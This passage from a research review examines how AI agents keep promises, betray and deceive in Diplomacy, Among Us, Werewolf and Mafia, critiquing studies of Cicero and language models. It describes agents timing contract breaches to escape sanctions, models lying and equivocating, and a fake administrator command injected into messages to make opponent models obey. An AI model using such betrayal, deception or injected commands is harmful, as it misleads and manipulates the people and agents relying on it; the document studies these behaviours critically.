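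Both types of deviating agent did clearly better than agents that kept their word, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. Even forgetting a contract helps an agent, because its partner has given up some options while the agent keeps all of its own.

The researchers then tried two defenses. A Binary Negotiator refuses further contracts for the rest of the game with any player who breaks one with it. This greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and in some mixes reversed it. A Sanctioning Agent also punishes the offender by maximizing, from then on, its own chance of winning minus the offender's. For example, it would choose orders that leave it at 0.18 and the offender at 0.15 over orders that leave it at 0.20 and the offender at 0.25. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents.

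Kramár and colleagues' Learned Deviator keeps every contract until two conditions hold: breaking a deal would bring a large enough immediate gain, and its partners could do little in response. The second condition holds when all its partners are weak, or when one partner dominates the remaining players and so would be trying to stop it anyway. Once both conditions hold, the agent becomes a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tested it against six Sanctioning Agents with many thresholds for the two conditions, running more than 40,000 games for each setting.

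| Best Learned Deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn when it first broke one | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Wins in those games | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent | Wins 1.7% more often | Wins 1.0% more often |

If the deviator breaks a contract early, it loses a partner and makes an enemy for the rest of the game, so the best time to break one is near the end. The deviator won more than half the games in which it broke a contract, but it waited until it was already in a strong position, so breaking the contract may not have caused the win. Kramár and colleagues note that people sometimes play Diplomacy the same way, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

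The agents' honesty also depends on how the researchers designed them. Every Sanctioning Agent punishes every offense against it and never forgives, and the deviator could adjust only two numbers. An agent that could learn more freely might find other ways to cheat, such as breaking contracts only in ways that barely hurt anyone.

The defense also might not last if all the agents could learn. The threat of punishment helps a Sanctioning Agent by discouraging betrayal, but carrying it out after a betrayal lowers the agent's own chance of winning, especially when many players break contracts. Agents could therefore learn to stop punishing, which would make betrayal worthwhile again. Sanctioning Agents might also start breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of them is close to an equilibrium but not quite in one. They suggest that repeated games against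 the same opponents, or reputations that carry over between games, might help keep agents honest.

### Is breaking a contract deception?

Kramár and colleagues describe the Learned Deviator's communication as almost entirely truthful because it keeps almost all its contracts. But keeping a promise is different from making it sincerely, and we can tell from an agent's program whether it was sincere. Simple and Conditional Deviators choose deals exactly as honest agents do, and they consider whether to break a contract only after agreeing to it. They are therefore opportunists, but they aren't lying when they agree.

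There is a stronger case for calling the Conditional Deviator deceptive. Its partner expects it to keep the deal, and it chooses its orders assuming the partner will do so, then profits from the partner's mistake. But it doesn't sign contracts in order to create that mistake. An agent that valued each contract by what it could gain from breaking it would do that, and might offer generous terms that no honest agent would. Kramár and colleagues didn't test such an agent, but their results show that broken promises can do a lot of damage even when no agent set out to deceive.

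The contracts also leave agents little else to lie about, because every agent can see the whole board and can only promise what it will do next turn. An agent can't falsely warn a neighbor of an attack, or use conversation to regain trust after a betrayal.

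## What does free conversation add in Diplomacy?

The contracts in Kramár and colleagues' experiments cover only one turn's orders. In full-press Diplomacy, players can also plan years ahead, pass on what a rival told them, apologize for an attack, or flatter a neighbor they are about to invade. This gives them more ways to cooperate and deceive.

### What people write before they betray an ally

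*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) analyzes 145,000 messages from 249 online games between people. The researchers used players' orders to tell friends from enemies, counting support for another player's unit as friendly and invading that player or supporting their enemy as hostile. A friendship required at least two consecutive friendly acts, returned by the other side, over at least three seasons. If it ended with two or more hostile acts, the player who committed the first one was the betrayer. The researchers paired each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar stage of the game, that never ended in betrayal.

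In one example, Germany proposes a joint plan to Austria, a long-standing ally. Austria calls the plan perfect and thanks Germany warmly, then invades Germany.

This was fairly typical. Eventual betrayers wrote more positive sentences than players in lasting friendships, and they talked less about future plans than their victims did. As the betrayal approached, they became even more positive but less polite, while the victims became more polite and made more requests. Niculae and colleagues suggest that the betrayers' positive tone may have been overcompensation. The victims may also have helped cause the break, since a partner who keeps making plans and requests can become a burden.

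These signs are weak. A classifier that used only the language correctly classified 57 percent of seasons by whether they came from a friendship that would end in betrayal, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 52 percent of the time. Niculae and colleagues point out that the victims did no better than chance, but this follows from how the researchers chose the cases. A player who saw the attack coming would have stopped cooperating or struck first, so the data contain mostly betrayals that surprised the victim.

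### How often do people lie, and who notices?

An attack on an ally doesn't show whether the attacker lied beforehand. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues therefore asked senders to mark their own lies during the game and recipients to mark the messages they suspected were lies.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used the same method in 24 games that mixed people with AI agents. Players could mark anything they considered deceptive, including hedging about an alliance. Of the 2,276 messages people sent to each other, they marked 45, or about 2 percent, as lies. Recipients suspected 162 of the messages but caught only five of the 45 lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

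So players rarely lie in these games, and others hardly ever notice when they do. Lying can still matter, since a single well-timed lie can decide a game. The figures also leave out deception that the sender didn't consider deceptive or didn't want to admit.

### How Cicero connects messages to moves

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that Meta's Cicero was the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in full-press Diplomacy. Cicero combines a language model with a separate planning program that chooses the moves.

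Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Meta's description of how Cicero plans. Cicero first uses its conversations to predict what every player will order this turn and what the others expect Cicero to do. An algorithm called piKL then improves these predictions over several rounds. In each round, it looks for orders with a higher expected score, given what the other players will probably do, while staying close to the original predictions. Diplodocus, the silent agent from the previous section, makes a similar trade-off between scoring well and playing like a person.

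The language model then writes messages that fit the plan. Suppose Cicero is playing France and intends to move a fleet to Portugal and an army to Marseilles. The language model receives these moves along with the conversation, so it might write to England that the fleet is heading south. Before Cicero sends anything, filters are meant to remove messages that contain errors.

Conversation can therefore affect Cicero's play in two ways. What other players write changes Cicero's predictions, and what Cicero writes may change their orders.

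Meta tested Cicero in an anonymous online league. According to Meta AI, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and sent an average of 130 messages per game. It scored more than twice as much as its opponents on average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. These results don't show how much of Cicero's success came from talking, because an agent with excellent tactics and mediocre conversation could have achieved the same score.

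### Does Cicero need to talk to win?

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to separate the two by having seven copies of Cicero play each other. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. The researchers ran 60 games under each of three conditions, for a total of 180:

- In the natural-language condition, the three copies wrote to each other in ordinary English.
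- In the moves-only condition, only messages about game actions got through. A program picked these out by translating English into abstract meaning representation, a machine-readable notation for who does what.
- In the random condition, the software sent messages taken from old Diplomacy games. They came from the same year of play and the same pair of countries, but they had nothing to do with the current position.

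Each game ran for 14 rounds of moves, with ten minutes of conversation before each. The researchers estimated how the type of message and the country played affected a player's supply centers. The moves-only condition did best, adding 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect could be zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6).

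Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that tactics drive Cicero's results. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an article from the university where some of them work, likewise says that negotiation skills contribute little to how well Cicero plays.

The experiment gives good evidence that talking affects these agents' results much less than which country they play. It doesn't rule out a useful benefit, though. Seven players share 34 supply centers, so a gain of 0.9 centers would be nearly a fifth of an average share. The estimate also compares meaningful messages with random ones, not with silence. If random messages confused the copies that received them, the comparison would overstate the benefit of meaningful messages, which makes the small effect more striking. But if a friendly message helps whatever it says, the comparison would miss that benefit.

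### Why did contracts help so much more?

This result seems to conflict with the contract experiments, where agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones. But those contracts were binding, unlike Cicero's messages.

The biggest difference is that agents in the 2.49 experiment had to keep their contracts. A player could leave a border unguarded or commit a unit to a joint attack without the risk that its partner would do something else. A copy of Cicero that promises to support an attack can still change its plan, so the copy that receives the message treats it only as evidence of what the sender will do. That evidence may add little, because a copy of Cicero can already predict its partner's orders fairly well from the board. People know less about how their partners think, so they should gain more from messages. As the previous section described, their support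 for each other was about three times as likely to be effective in games with private messages as in games without any.

The contract agents also used a negotiation procedure designed to find orders that benefited both sides, whereas Cicero's language model learned to write like human players rather than to find the message that would help most. Cicero's messages might therefore add little even in a game where better ones would help a lot.

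Another difference is that the contract experiments counted wins, while Wongkamjan and colleagues counted supply centers, over far fewer games. The advantage from contracts also grew with the number of negotiators, and only three copies of Cicero could talk. To find out what matters most, researchers could let copies of Cicero agree on moves in English and then make those agreements binding. If their results improved sharply, commitment would be what they had lacked. If not, the copies were probably failing to find good deals.

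### How did Cicero do when people knew it was there?

The 24 games with people had two to four human players each, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the games. Since it held 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. Cicero's advantage over people depended heavily on the country. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers and people with 1.0, but as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

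The format may have favored Cicero. Each round of conversation lasted only ten minutes, and a copy of Cicero sent about twice as many messages per game as a human player. Wongkamjan and colleagues say this volume might have overwhelmed inexperienced players and that longer turns might have improved the conversation.

The researchers measured two effects of talking, broken commitments and persuasion. They identified broken commitments by comparing the moves a player had promised or agreed to with that player's final orders. To measure persuasion, they asked people to enter their planned orders before any conversation and took Cicero's initial plan from its internal records. They counted persuasion as successful if one player suggested a move that wasn't in the other's plan and the other then made it.

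| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero tried to persuade about equally often, in around 8 percent of their messages, but people persuaded other people about twice as often as Cicero did. A player counted as persuaded may have arrived at the suggested move independently, but this could happen with any sender, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Distrust might explain some of the difference. Wongkamjan and colleagues told people that they would face a computer, and people marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as suspected lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people.

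People also lied more to Cicero. They marked 273 of their messages to it (about 5 percent) as lies, compared with 2 percent of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this to people not expecting Cicero to hold a grudge.

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how well people could tell which players were Cicero. They used an F-score, which combines the share of a player's identifications that were right with the share of the actual agents the player found. A perfect score is 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first round to 0.81 at the end, and even people playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77.

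These scores overstate how well people could identify Cicero. On average, about four of a person's six opponents were Cicero, so labeling everyone as Cicero would get an F-score of about 0.8. People may have learned to recognize Cicero's style, or they may just have realized that most of their opponents were programs. In Meta's league, by contrast, players didn't know to look for a program, and Cicero's ability to pass as human may have depended on that. The researchers asked only afterward whether anyone had suspected a program.

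### Was Cicero honest?

Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's achievements. The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes the original paper's claim that its design made the agent "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Rock Paper Shotgun quotes Mike Lewis, one of the developers, as saying Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changes its mind. On Reddit, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, gave a strategic reason for this design, saying that the best human players rarely lie because lying destroys the trust they have built.

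Peter Park and colleagues rejected this account in the 2024 journal version of their survey *AI Deception*. According to PeerJ, they accuse Cicero of premeditated deception, breaking deals and telling outright falsehoods. Valuetainment's *Study* quotes a more specific charge, that Cicero planned to build a fake alliance.

Both sides agree that Cicero breaks deals, but they disagree about whether it lies by making deals it already plans to break.

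Cicero's design supports Meta's account in the simplest cases, because the language model receives the planned moves and generates messages meant to be consistent with them. But the design offers less protection against other kinds of deception. The planning described above predicts orders for the current turn, so a promise of lasting friendship may not reflect any plan. The language model also learned from human players, who say many things unrelated to their next orders. Jonathan May, who coauthored the paper by Wongkamjan and colleagues, told USC Viterbi that Cicero repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that its talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing."

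The broken-commitment figures don't support a claim as strong as May's, but they are also weak evidence that Cicero is honest. About half of the broken commitments the software flagged were false alarms, and it missed about three in ten of the real ones. It also checked only promises of specific moves against the orders players gave. In one game, a human playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Turkey and then deceived it, and the software missed this because Italy had never promised a particular move. It could miss a fake alliance of the kind Park and colleagues describe for the same reason. Because Cicero couldn't label its own lies as people did, the finding that it is less deceptive than people rests on this one measure.

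Cicero's internal records could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could use them to compare each message with the orders Cicero was planning when it sent the message, not just the orders it finally gave. Wongkamjan and colleagues collected 2,632 of Cicero's plans but used them only to measure persuasion.

Even if Cicero broke promises only because its plans had changed, Meta's defense would be incomplete. Cicero would not have lied, but it could still profit from its partners' mistaken trust, like the Conditional Deviators in the contract experiments.

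### Which messages go with success?

If Cicero's conversation adds little, human conversation may show what it lacks. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 games between people. The eight tactics they labeled included discussing moves, sharing information about other players, building rapport and apologizing.

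All eight tactics were correlated with larger gains in supply centers over the year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), followed by rapport at 0.20. Programs that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain were right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always giving the more common answer. Eventual winners also used more of the tactics than losers, even when both held the same number of supply centers.

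The link between these tactics and success may not be causal, because players who are doing well may have more to discuss. Someone planning a joint attack has to talk about moves, and neighbors have more reason to negotiate with a player who is about to expand. The finding fits the experiments on agents in one respect, since talk about concrete moves had the strongest link to success here, and contracts that specified exact orders helped silent agents more than simple peace agreements did.

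Li and colleagues also asked three fairly small language models to write the next message in 1,000 human negotiations. The models' mix of tactics differed from people's, and all three fell short in reassuring their partners and sharing personal thoughts. Further training on 18,420 messages from people who were gaining supply centers brought the models' style closer to that of humans. The researchers didn't test whether this training made the models better at Diplomacy. Cicero gives reason to doubt that it would, since it also learned from human messages but persuaded people only half as often as other people did.

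### Do general-purpose language models keep their promises?

Cicero needed special training and a separate planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that lets ordinary language models play the full game without either. The harness gives each model a text description of the board, a list of legal moves, and a private diary. The models negotiate for three rounds before each set of orders. In the main experiments, the model being tested played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model.

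To track promises, Duffy and colleagues used two instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o as judges. One identified promises in France's messages, and the other compared them with the orders that followed. The table shows how often four models broke each kind of promise, based on eight games per model.

| Promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 23.2% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
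| Non-aggression | 18.9% | 28.7% | 34.1% | 49.3% |
| Joint attack | 59.8% | 78.1% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Support for a unit | 65.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% | 71.8% |

The models broke 60 to 78 percent of their promises to attack together or support another player. Across all kinds of promises, the rate ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks more often than the others, but this explains little of the difference. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and broken each kind as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48 percent.

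Duffy and colleagues' figures are shares of promises, so they aren't comparable with Cicero's much lower 0.8 percent, which is a share of all messages. Most of those messages contain no promise that could be broken.

Duffy and colleagues call the broken promises betrayals and suggest that the models understand strategic cost, since they keep the promises that limit them least. A simpler explanation is that the models were bad at giving orders. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but supporting an attack requires a correct order that matches the partner's exact move, and the judges counted failures to act as broken promises. The game rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders, and the researchers identify invalid support orders as a particular problem. With one early prompt, Mistral-Small also ordered its units to stay where they were 58.9 percent of the time. A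 model that does this will keep most of its peace agreements and break most of its promises to attack, even without a strategy.

Stronger wording in the prompt cut Mistral-Small's share of stationary orders to 24.1 percent and made its support orders more successful. Rerunning the promise test with the new prompt would show how many of the broken promises came from poor play. The judges are another source of error, since repeated runs of GPT-4o agreed only moderately with each other. The high rates of broken promises therefore show that these models are unreliable allies, but not that they planned to betray anyone.

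### What does conversation change for language models?

Duffy and colleagues also compared two of the strongest models they tested, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, with and without conversation. Each played separately against the same opponents and was scored on how long it survived, how many supply centers it held, and how early it won. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance.

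The researchers had noticed that o3 stayed on good terms with other players even when its army was large. They suspected that friendly relations made it reluctant to take territory from its allies, and they see the result as support. If they are right, conversation can hurt a strong player by creating obligations. But the lead with messages is so uncertain that the drop from 3.1 to 0.65 may be chance. Even if the drop is real, talking might have helped Kimi-K2 rather than hurt o3. Counting how often o3 passed up an easy attack on an ally in each version would be a more direct test.

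A separate experiment gives clearer evidence that words alone can change other agents' attitudes. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which all six of Turkey's opponents considered it an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over using one of six methods, and tested each method 20 times. Mistral-Small played all the opponents. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness had almost no effect. Lies improved an opponent's attitude in 11 percent of attempts, and sincere apologies also worked better than appeals to reason.

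The most effective method was a fake administrator's command, unrelated to Diplomacy, that told the recipient to obey. The researchers gave it to Turkey to insert into its messages, and it succeeded 31 percent of the time. Free conversation exposed the agents to this kind of manipulation, because a player limited to proposing contracts or peace could not have sent the command.

The experiment tested only one recipient model, a fairly weak one, and newer models may resist such commands better. It recorded how opponents rated Turkey after one phase of negotiation, not whether they stopped attacking it, so an agent that replied obediently and then attacked Turkey anyway would count as persuaded.

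## How do language models lie, and detect lies, in hidden-role games?

Hidden-role games, unlike Diplomacy, leave a record that researchers can use to check many of the players' claims. Many studies still judge deception mainly by how often the impostors win, which is a poor measure.

### How can an impostor win without fooling anyone?

Suppose three players are left in a game of Among Us. Ida is the impostor, and Jon and Kim are crewmates. Ida will win if she kills one more player. When a meeting starts, Jon and Kim each think there is a 50 percent chance that Ida is the impostor, since each knows only that the impostor is one of the other two. Ida says she was in the Electrical room during the last killing. Jon says that he was there himself and didn't see her. His suspicion of Ida rises to 90 percent, and Kim's to 70 percent. Jon votes for Ida and Ida votes for Jon, but Kim isn't sure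 enough to vote. The vote is tied, so nobody leaves, and Ida kills Kim and wins.

Ida told one lie, and neither listener believed it. She won because Kim mistakenly abstained. With one kill left, abstaining loses the game whoever the impostor is, so Kim should have voted for the player she suspected more. Measured by win rate, this game is a success for the deceiver, while a game in which Ida fooled everyone but the crew finished its tasks first would be a failure.

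AmongUs-X, the second project in Mirakhor's thesis, had a similar result across 21 models from seven families and 8,718 games of a text version of Among Us. When models played against copies of themselves, Llama-3.2-3B won 60 percent of its games as the impostor, more than any other model, but it was also the worst at identifying impostors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the best at identifying them, won only 13.3 percent of its games as the impostor.

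Cross-play partly solves this problem because every model's impostors can face the same mix of crews. Researchers can then give each model separate ratings for deceiving and detecting, much as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did by role in Werewolf. But a rating based on wins would still give Ida full credit.

### Which false statements are lies?

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim players make against the game log. The game resembles Among Us, with five crewmates and one impostor, and the software records where everyone is throughout the game. Afterward, a language model breaks each statement into separate claims, such as "I was in Storage" or "I saw Leo in Admin," and a program compares them with the log. A person who reviewed 200 of these claims and verdicts found one error.

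The researchers ran 270 games with three models. Each model played 90 games as the crew and 90 as the impostor, against itself and the other two.

| Model | Wins as crew | False location and sighting claims as crew | Wins as impostor | Outright false claims as impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% | 13.3% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% | 32.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 27.8% | 22.0% |

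The differences between crews could easily be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.7 probably is a weaker impostor than the other two.

Crewmates have little reason to lie about where they were, so their false claims are mostly mistakes. Across all three models, 15.1 percent of crewmates' checkable claims about locations and sightings were wrong. (The paper's abstract attributes this rate to the strongest agent, but in the results it is the overall figure.) One crewmate reported seeing a player who was already dead. Impostors' claims were outright false 22.1 percent of the time. That figure also covers other kinds of claims, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but many of the impostors' false claims may also have been mistakes.

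Counting every wrong accusation as a lie would also greatly exaggerate how much models deceive, because a villager in Werewolf or a crewmate in Among Us who accuses someone without evidence is usually guessing. Of the crewmates' accusations, 45.0 percent were based on something the accuser had seen, 43.4 percent named a player whom someone else had already named in that meeting, and the other 11.5 percent had neither kind of support.

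Yuan and colleagues call the impostors' lies crude because the impostors almost never told lies that were close to the truth, such as claiming to have stayed in a room the whole time after only passing through it. But the log contains far more than any player sees. If Ida lies about having been in a room that nobody else entered, her claim is completely false, but nobody can disprove it.

In meetings where the impostor told a checkable lie, the crew ejected the impostor 75.2 percent of the time. This doesn't show that they noticed the lie, since someone may have seen the killing. To find out, one could compare these meetings with similar ones in which the impostor said nothing false.

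A game log doesn't record what a speaker intended, so *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) used self-reports. It ran 100 eight-player games of Werewolf with language models that it doesn't name. After each statement, the speaker privately reported whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged it too. Self-reports can in principle separate a lie from an honest mistake, but villagers called 107 of their own 150 statements deceptive (71 percent), close to the Werewolves' 56 of 74 (76 percent). Villagers gain little by misleading each other, so they were probably counting caution and omissions as deception.

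The paper's headline figure, that Werewolves deceive in 31 percent of turns, is much lower, and Agarwal and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also report 7,320 statements in total, but their breakdown by role covers 324. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of models' beliefs in games with hidden information, calls such self-reports a weaker standard than logged facts.

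### Did the listeners believe it?

Deception requires a false belief, and neither a log nor a confession shows whether the listener formed one. Mirakhor therefore asked every player for the probability that each of the others was an impostor, once before the discussion and once just before the vote. An impostor's score for a meeting is the average, over the living crewmates, of

suspicion before − suspicion after.

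Ida's score would be ((0.5 − 0.9) + (0.5 − 0.7)) / 2 = −0.3. A positive score would mean she looked more innocent after the discussion than before.

In the 1,920 self-play games, all 21 models averaged negative scores as impostors, from −0.167 to −0.005. In the 6,798 cross-play games, a model's rating as a crewmate had a correlation of 0.81 with its skill at identifying impostors. Its rating as an impostor had a correlation of only 0.22 with the deception score, and 0.47 with a measure that combines killing and staying alive. Two other standard rating systems gave similar results. Mirakhor concludes that no rating based only on wins and losses can measure deception.

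That conclusion is only as reliable as the deception score, which reflects everything said in a meeting, not just the impostor's words. Suppose a witness's testimony would have raised suspicion of Ida from 50 to 95 percent, but she talked it down to 60. Her score would be −0.10, even though she had deceived her listeners effectively. A better test would rerun the meeting with the impostor silent and compare the listeners' final beliefs.

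The harness also influenced both lying and lie detection. It checked players' claims about where they had been against the log and put a "LIE DETECTED" flag in the listeners' prompts when a claim was false, help that real players don't get. This alone could explain much of why discussion made impostors look guiltier. The harness gave impostors a prepared alibi and a menu of three lies, and rejected statements in which they gave themselves away. It therefore accounted for part of the lying in these games, since 54.6 percent of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi with the check on statements switched on, compared with 17.8 percent without it.

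It is also unclear whether the stated beliefs are real. For the open models, Mirakhor also measured how likely the model was to answer "Yes" rather than "No" when asked if a particular player was the impostor. In cross-play, both the stated beliefs and this yes-or-no measure were well calibrated. For example, about 70 percent of players given a 70 percent chance of being an impostor were impostors. In self-play, the yes-or-no measure was poorly calibrated for individual models, which Mirakhor attributes to having less data.

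Asking players about their beliefs may also change the game, because a player that has just written down a suspicion may stick to it when voting. MafiaScope, a tool described in *Confident at the moment of action*, avoids this by questioning a copy of each agent after every public statement and keeping the answers out of the game. Belief questions could also measure nonverbal deception, such as pretending to do a task, which *Lies We Can See* (2026) studies in a Minecraft version of Among Us.

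### Do impostors lie outright or stay vague?

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text games of Among Us with four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2. They had Google's Gemini sort statements by type of deception. It labeled 91.2 percent as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language that misleads), only 2.2 percent as false statements, and 0.7 percent as concealment. The rest were missing or unclear. A typical equivocation was "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

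Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright falsehoods but permits or even rewards vagueness. Their figures don't establish this, though it is plausible, because the categories they list don't include honest speech. A crewmate who really was near Storage and saw nothing might say exactly the same words, and "equivocation" would be the closest label available. Equivocation was also the most common label for both crewmates and impostors, as one would expect if it covered a lot of ordinary vagueness.

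The labels describe wording and don't come from checking each claim against a log. A sentence such as "I was in Medbay the whole time" looks the same whether it is true or false. This may be one reason the share of false statements is so much lower than in Yuan and colleagues' games, although the models and the counting method also differ.

None of the types of deception predicted who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to growing suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so players make more statements of every kind. Counting equivocations per statement would show whether pressure makes impostors vaguer.

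### Can a reader spot the deceivers from their words?

Deceivers might give themselves away through their style even when nobody can check their claims. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. Each game had 12 players, four of them wolves.

Cui and colleagues compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, and adjusted for the model and the length of the statement. They left out players with special roles because those players talk about different things, which would have made a comparison of the two teams misleading. A Seer, for example, reports inspections. A basic text classifier could distinguish special roles on the good side from ordinary villagers with 89.8 percent accuracy, although neither group was on the deceiving side.

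Wolves used more words expressing certainty, but also more words expressing uncertainty, so confidence alone doesn't identify them. Their higher count of emotional words came almost entirely from the Chinese word *tai* ("too"), which appears in phrases like "too much of a coincidence" and need not express emotion. People also rated 392 statements without knowing the speakers' roles, and their ratings showed that wolves defended themselves at more length than seemed necessary, talked more about themselves, and worked harder to seem trustworthy.

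Five language models then judged from a single statement whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager. They were right 60.8 to 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This ability is real but modest, and it isn't quite lie detection, because nobody checked whether the statements were true. Wolves also differ from villagers in what they know and want, as well as in how much they lie.

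In another experiment, six models wrote statements for the same points in the same games, first as a villager and then as a wolf told to speak like a villager. They used more words expressing certainty as wolves. The prompt can therefore change a model's wording even when the conversation so far is identical.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) ran 35 games of Mafia between language models and compared them with 28 games they had collected from people. Each model game had ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, two of them mafiosi. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript with the roles removed, first up to day one, then up to day two and so on, and named two suspects each time.

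| Transcripts | At least one mafioso found | Both found | At least one, by random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 8.1% | 37.8% |
| People | 58.6% | 12.6% | 40.3% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do, but their evidence is weak. The gap of about six points in the first column is smaller than its standard error, even if we treat the transcripts as independent, which they aren't because most games appear several times. The order also reverses on the fourth day, although only 17 games lasted that long.

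The transcripts also differ in more than how well the mafiosi lied. An average GPT-4o game had 269 messages of about 110 words each, while an average human game had 73 messages of about six words each. The detector may have found the GPT-4o mafiosi harder to identify because ten copies of one model sound alike, rather than because two of them lied well. Putting a single GPT-4o agent into games with people would be a fairer comparison, especially if the other players had to find the mafiosi themselves.

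### Do models deceive better than they detect?

Agarwal and colleagues argue that language models do lie and detect lies, and that their ability to deceive is growing faster than their ability to detect deception. Milkowski and Weninger cite a similar finding from Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Among Us: A Sandbox for Measuring and Detecting Agentic Deception* (2025). The paper uses a rating called Deception Elo and reports that reasoning models are often very good at deceiving but worse at detecting deception. Mirakhor reaches the opposite conclusion, that detection "is solved but deception is not."

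Listeners in *WOLF* detected lies poorly by the paper's own standard. When they called a statement deceptive, they were right 71 to 73 percent of the time, but speakers had labeled about 70 percent of all statements deceptive, so picking statements at random would have worked almost as well. Overall, 52 percent of their judgments were right, while calling every statement deceptive would have been right about 70 percent of the time. But many of the "lies" they missed were statements that villagers had labeled deceptive because they were holding something back, so these figures don't show that listeners would miss a Werewolf's false claim.

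The evidence that the Werewolves were good at deceiving is no better. How often they lied doesn't show how often anyone believed them, and their 70 wins in 100 games have the same problem as Ida's. Deception Elo has this problem too if, like an ordinary Elo rating, it depends on wins and losses.

Mirakhor's claim that detection is solved is also too strong. The detection score is one minus the average squared error of a player's probabilities, so a perfect detector scores 1. In games with two impostors among six players, crewmates averaged 0.749. At the start of such a game, a crewmate who knew nothing except the number of impostors could give each of the other five players a probability of 0.4. The average squared error would be

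0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24,

for a score of 0.76. The models did no better than this, although the comparison is rough because later meetings have fewer players. With one impostor among five players, they averaged 0.871, against about 0.81 for equal probabilities. They were better than guessing there, but they also had the software's lie flags to help them.

In these games, a lone impostor won 7 or 8 percent of the time, while two impostors won 54 percent of the time against four crewmates and 35 percent against five. Studies that use different numbers of impostors can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models.

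Games between copies of one model can't show whether it is better at lying or at detecting lies, because every successful lie is also a failure to detect one. Researchers could use an outside standard, comparing models in both roles with people, or with the best possible play where someone has calculated it. Kao and colleagues come closest, but they compare models with people only as deceivers, and their detector isn't a player. Until someone makes the comparison for both roles, claims that models lie better than they detect lies, or the reverse, remain unproven.

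The age of the models further limits the evidence. GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.2 all date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison with people and the finding about equivocation are weak evidence about current systems. Mirakhor tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, alongside several small open ones. Yuan and colleagues tested the most capable models in these studies, but even those now have successors.

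## What changes when discussion is switched on or off?

The most direct way to find out what talking adds to a game is to play it with and without discussion. The results are easy to misread because discussion carries both lies and true information. In the earlier Werewolf game, Ana lied about being the Seer, but Ben told the village the truth about her. Banning speech would remove both the Werewolves' best lie and the village's only hard evidence. The Werewolves might then win more often, even though lying had helped them.

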